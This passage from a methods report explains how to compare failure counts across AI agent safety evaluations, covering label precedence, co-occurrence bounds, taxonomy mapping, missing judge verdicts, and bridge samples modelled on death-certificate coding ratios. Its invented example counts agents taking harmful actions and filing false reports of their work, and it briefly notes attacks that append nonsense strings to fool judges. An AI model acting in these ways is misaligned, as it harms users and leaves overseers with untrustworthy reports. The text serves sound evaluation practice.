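The limits can sometimes show which evaluation had more runs with a harmful action. If the tools-first report had listed 40 tool errors, 20 false reports and 10 harmful actions, at most 70 runs could have contained a harmful action. That is fewer than 80, although a difference this small could still be due to chance.

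A reader who knows that the reports cover the same runs and flags can combine them to estimate how many failures contain a false report. The harm-first report shows that 80 failures contain a harmful action and 50 contain only a tool error. The tools-first report shows that 30 contain only a harmful action. Removing the 50 and the 30 from the 190 flagged failures leaves 110. Each of these contains a false report unless it contains only a harmful action and a tool error. At most 50 can be exceptions, because 30 of the 80 failures with a harmful action contain nothing else. Between 60 and 110 failures therefore contain a false report. The true number is 90.

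The middle of a range isn't a good estimate. Prejzner's published labels for Llama-PLLuM-8B give a range of 6 to 136 for formatting faults and 4 to 140 for tool fixation. The actual number of formatting faults was 25, near the bottom of its range, while the number for tool fixation was 100, well above the middle.

Knowing how many failures had more than one flag can narrow the ranges considerably. Suppose the harm-first report also listed 80 such failures. Any tool errors missing from its labels must be among those 80, so the maximum for tool errors falls from 190 to 130. The same figure in the tools-first report would cut the maximum for harmful actions from 190 to 110.

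These limits assume that evaluators followed the stated order and that failures in the catch-all class have no flags. If the order is unknown, or annotators chose the main fault by judgement, the maximum for every category is the total number of failures with a named fault.

### Mapping categories by definition

Two evaluations often divide failures differently. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons so that its results are compatible with other work. Several major labs also refer to this list, but many organisations still use different definitions.

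When two evaluations use different lists of categories, both have to be mapped to broader ones before their rates can be compared. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps prompts from several safety test sets to eight kinds of hazard. It defines these by how the harm happens or what needs protection, so it separates self-harm from injury to others, and misuse of personal data from hacking. Each prompt is assigned the hazard chosen for its original category. This saves a lot of work because nobody relabels individual prompts, but if a category covers two hazards, all of its prompts are counted under one of them.

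A category's name doesn't reliably show which failures it contains. Zhu and colleagues use "tool invocation error" for cases where the agent called a nonexistent tool or used invalid parameters. *AgentRx* uses "system failure" for cases such as an unreachable service. A summary might list both as "tool errors", but only the first is the agent's mistake. The two categories could be merged, but the combined category would no longer help a developer decide what to repair.

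The same behaviour can also belong in different categories depending on its effect. In an example from Pitre and colleagues, a group of models drifts from one answer to another during a debate. This is a decision failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, but a recovery failure if later discussion pulls the group away from the right answer. A reader comparing rates might therefore have to split another study's "answer drift" category, which requires the transcripts.

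Some categories need to be merged because they describe the same thing. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) finds this problem in TRAIL, a taxonomy of agent errors. In one run, a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory. Annotators marked this step as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" and cited the same evidence for each. That run should count once in the merged category.

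Single-label counts can give an exact total for a merged category if its parts rank at the top of the precedence order. In the harm-first report, 80 harmful actions plus 60 false reports give the exact number of runs with either fault, 140. The tools-first report has 30 + 50 = 80 labels for the same two categories, but some or all of the 110 runs it labels as tool errors could also have these faults, so the total could be anywhere from 80 to 190. If several merges make sense, a good choice is one whose parts rank first in both reports.

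Evaluations that share a list of categories can still use different methods. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the risks they cover and, separately, by six aspects of how they measure those risks. Benchmarks often differ in both respects, which helps explain why they reach contradictory conclusions.

### Missing labels and margins of error

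Missing labels can change a failure rate by more than the gap between two systems. Beesetty ran 12 models on 198 problems each but excluded 60 records, mostly because the judge returned an empty verdict. Qwen2.5-32b accounted for 28 of the excluded records, while five other models had none.

| Model | Failures / usable records | Failure rate | Range if missing records count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
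| Qwen2.5-32b | 108 / 170 | 63.5% | 54.5%–68.7% |
| Deepseek-r1:32b | 117 / 197 | 59.4% | 59.1%–59.6% |

Qwen appears to fail more often, but counting its missing records as successes would reverse the order. That assumption is extreme, and the true rate may well be close to 63.5%. Still, the published records don't show which model did worse.

After correcting for judge errors where the error rates are known, the last step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose two agents take harmful actions in 8.0% and 6.0% of 1,000 runs each. The difference is 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.2 points, so the agents could be equally safe.

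That margin is accurate only if the runs are independent. Runs on the same task tend to fail together, which makes the real margin wider. Beesetty's 2,316 records, for instance, come from only eight problem structures. Evaluators can allow for this by using the task, rather than the run, as the unit of calculation.

If a rate is known only to lie between two limits, the margin of error extends below the lower limit and above the upper one. More runs would reduce the margin but would not bring the limits closer together, because the missing information is about the labels.

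### Labelling the same cases twice

Evaluators who change their taxonomy can measure the effect with a bridge sample, a set of cases labelled under both the old and new schemes. Dividing a category's new count by its old count gives a conversion ratio.

US health statisticians have long used this method for causes of death. A death certificate may list several conditions, and coders apply the rules of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to choose one underlying cause. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth, which has about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and different rules for choosing the cause.

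*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measured the break using 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 that were coded under both revisions. The ratio of ICD–10 to ICD–9 deaths for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, so about 30% fewer deaths fell under this heading in ICD–10. The main reason was a change in a precedence rule. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and the new rule treats it as a consequence of many more conditions, so coders more often choose the other condition as the underlying cause of death.

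Without an adjustment, deaths from influenza and pneumonia seemed to fall by 30.7% in one year, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary comparability ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so the fall on a comparable basis was 0.7%. CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 0.6974.

The statisticians also had to keep changes in the summary tables from affecting the ratios. Miniño and Anderson explain in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that the old table put accidents and the adverse effects of medical treatment under one heading, while the new table separates them. Dividing the new accident count by the old combined count would have mixed this change with the effect of the coding rules, so the statisticians assigned the old codes to the new headings before calculating any ratios.

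The public file has 2,318,212 records, of which 21,290 (0.9%) lack a usable new code. Miniño and Anderson kept and marked these records so users can check whether the records differ from the rest. AI evaluators could do the same with cases that a judge fails to label.

A comparability ratio has its own uncertainty. The Wisconsin health department's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* adjusts the 1998 count of septicemia deaths to 379, with a 95% range of 375.3 to 382.7. This range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. Chance variation in the number of deaths adds roughly ±38, so a comparison with 1999 needs a much wider margin.

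### When a conversion ratio doesn't transfer

A ratio can also hide movements that cancel out. A value of 1.00, for example, may mean that no cases moved or that equal numbers moved in and out of a category. A full table of old and new labels shows these movements. In the table below for the invented set, the rows are the harm-first labels and the columns are the tools-first labels.

| Label, harm first | Harmful action | False report | Tool or format error | No flag | Total |
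|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful action | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| False report | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Tool or format error | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **50** | **110** | **10** | **200** |

The conversion ratio for tool errors is 110/50, or 2.2. The ratio is 1 for the second agent in the earlier example, because its 110 tool errors never occur alongside other faults. Applying 2.2 to this agent would give 242 tool errors, more than twice the true number.

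Beesetty's results show that a ratio pooled over several models can be badly wrong for any one of them. Across the 12 models, moving Reasoning Drift ahead of Compositional Collapse reduces Collapse's share of failures from 76.4% to roughly 26.5%, a ratio of about 0.35. Applying that ratio to Claude Sonnet 5's share of 62.5% gives about 22%, but its actual share with Drift first is 51.6%. Sonnet's own ratio is 0.83, while that of Neural-Chat-7b is between 0.20 and 0.29.

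Ratios can also go out of date even when the rules stay the same. Anderson and colleagues calculated a ratio of 1.5536 for Alzheimer's disease, mainly because the old rules classified phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia. Doctors then reported such dementia more often, and deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. With the 1998 mix of deaths, the ratio would probably have been at least 1.69.

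CDC warns that its ratios may not apply to separate age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes can differ between groups. AI models are likely to vary more than these groups do, and developers change them deliberately. Evaluators should therefore label a bridge sample for each model they compare and repeat this after a major update.

Estimates from small bridge samples are imprecise. If evaluators relabel 40 failures that were labeled as harmful actions under the old scheme and 15 keep that label, the estimated share that keeps it is 37.5%, with a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points.

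### Checks worth making before publication

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure categories across models:

1. **Report co-occurrence.** If the judge sets the flags independently, counting the failures with more than one costs nothing.
2. **Change the order of the tests.** This takes one more pass over the existing verdicts. If the most common category changes, Beesetty recommends reporting a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
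3. **Validate on a shared sample.** Independent people should label the same cases as the judge, including hard ones.
4. **Audit systematic disagreements.** If the judge flags a fault much more often than people do, someone should read the cases that account for the gap.

The third check needs hard cases because a sample of the languages the models handle best can hide a judge's tendency to flag too much, as Beesetty's early reviews showed.

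A validation sample may not represent the whole test. Beesetty chose cases partly by the judge's verdicts, and 31 of the 142 wrong answers were in Bengali. Weighting the languages equally lowers the ratio of the judge's Collapse rate to the readers' from 1.81 to 1.38. Evaluators who validate a sample like this should not report its rates as benchmark results.

Checking the test questions can also take little work. Beesetty compared the numbers in each translation and found a Chinese question in which every apartment was vacant, instead of eight in each building complex. That changed the correct answer from 40 to 500. Without the check, the evaluation would have counted a correct solution to the Chinese question as a reasoning failure.

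Wan and colleagues advise red-teaming researchers to describe their criterion for harm, including how much it depends on whether the response follows the request and how much on the response's likely consequences. Researchers should choose a judge that fits this criterion and, if possible, check it on a small labelled sample, noting what the annotators know about the subject. They should report the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. Studies that compare models or attacks should also consider using more than one judge to see whether the conclusion holds.

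Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which may cause the model to produce odd responses that judges wrongly count as successes. The attack would then look more effective than it is.

Beesetty tested only one taxonomy and presents the wider lesson as a hypothesis. The checks are still worth making on other taxonomies, because two of the checks need only results that evaluators may already have.

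### Cost, confidentiality and fixed schemes

Human labelling takes the most time. *AgentRx* reports 62.5 hours of annotation for 170 transcripts, or about 22 minutes each. At that speed, having two people label 50 failures would take about 37 hours. That is a lot for a small team but modest for a lab that uses the results to decide whether to release a model. A team that can't spare the time can still publish co-occurrence and the effect of changing the order.

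Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold transcripts, which may contain customer data or instructions for causing harm, but a much weaker reason to withhold counts. With three flags, readers can recalculate every rate in the invented example from the counts for the eight possible combinations. Outsiders can't use those counts to check whether the judge was right, but a lab could give an independent evaluator confidential access to a sample of transcripts for that purpose.

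Some evaluators may prefer to keep one scheme for years and rely on the trend. Mengesha and colleagues make a reasonable case for this in incident monitoring. Stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods measured the same way. If a scheme always records half of the cases and the recorded number doubles, the true number has doubled too.

The argument fails if the share of actual cases that an evaluation records changes. In the invented agent example, the repair raised reported tool errors from 50 to 70, although the precedence order was fixed and the true number stayed at 110.

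For example, recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose by 6% from 1996 to 1998, while the coding rules stayed the same. The rise is 15% if presenile dementia is included, as Anderson and colleagues do to approximate the newer definition. Much of the increase was recorded as presenile dementia because of the words doctors wrote on death certificates.

Under a fixed scheme, rates are safer to compare for the top-ranked category, because the precedence rule never assigns its failures to another category. Evaluators still have to keep the tasks and the judge the same, or use a bridge sample when either changes.

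### A minimal report

Readers often want one number from a safety evaluation. The any-evidence rate for the most serious category, as a share of all runs, is usually a better choice than a single-label share because its meaning is clear and it doesn't depend on the order of the tests. In the invented set, this rate is 8.0%, the share of runs with a harmful action.

The table below has the other details needed to interpret that number. The percentages are shares of all runs, with 95% intervals that assume independent runs.

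| Item | Entry for the invented set |
|---|---|
| Unit and denominator | 1,000 runs, with none excluded |
| Criterion for harm | Attempts count even if a permission check stops them |
| All failures | 200 (20.0%; 17.6%–22.6%) |
| Harmful action | 80 (8.0%; 6.5%–9.8%), including 30 with no other fault |
| False report | 90 (9.0%; 7.4%–10.9%), including 30 with no other fault |
| Tool or format error | 110 (11.0%; 9.2%–13.1%), including 50 with no other fault |
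| Failures with several faults | 80: harm and false report 20, harm and tool error 20, false report and tool error 30, all three 10 |
| Failures with no flag | 10 (1.0%) |
| Cases the judge couldn't label | 0 |
| Order for single labels | Harmful action 80, false report 60, tool error 50 |
| Judge | Flags assumed correct here; a real report would give the prompt, model version, cutoff and measured error rates |

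A reader who has the combination counts and the tools-first report can recalculate that report's labels. Only 30 runs contain a harmful action and no other fault, so the 3.0% in that report is consistent with the 8.0% here.
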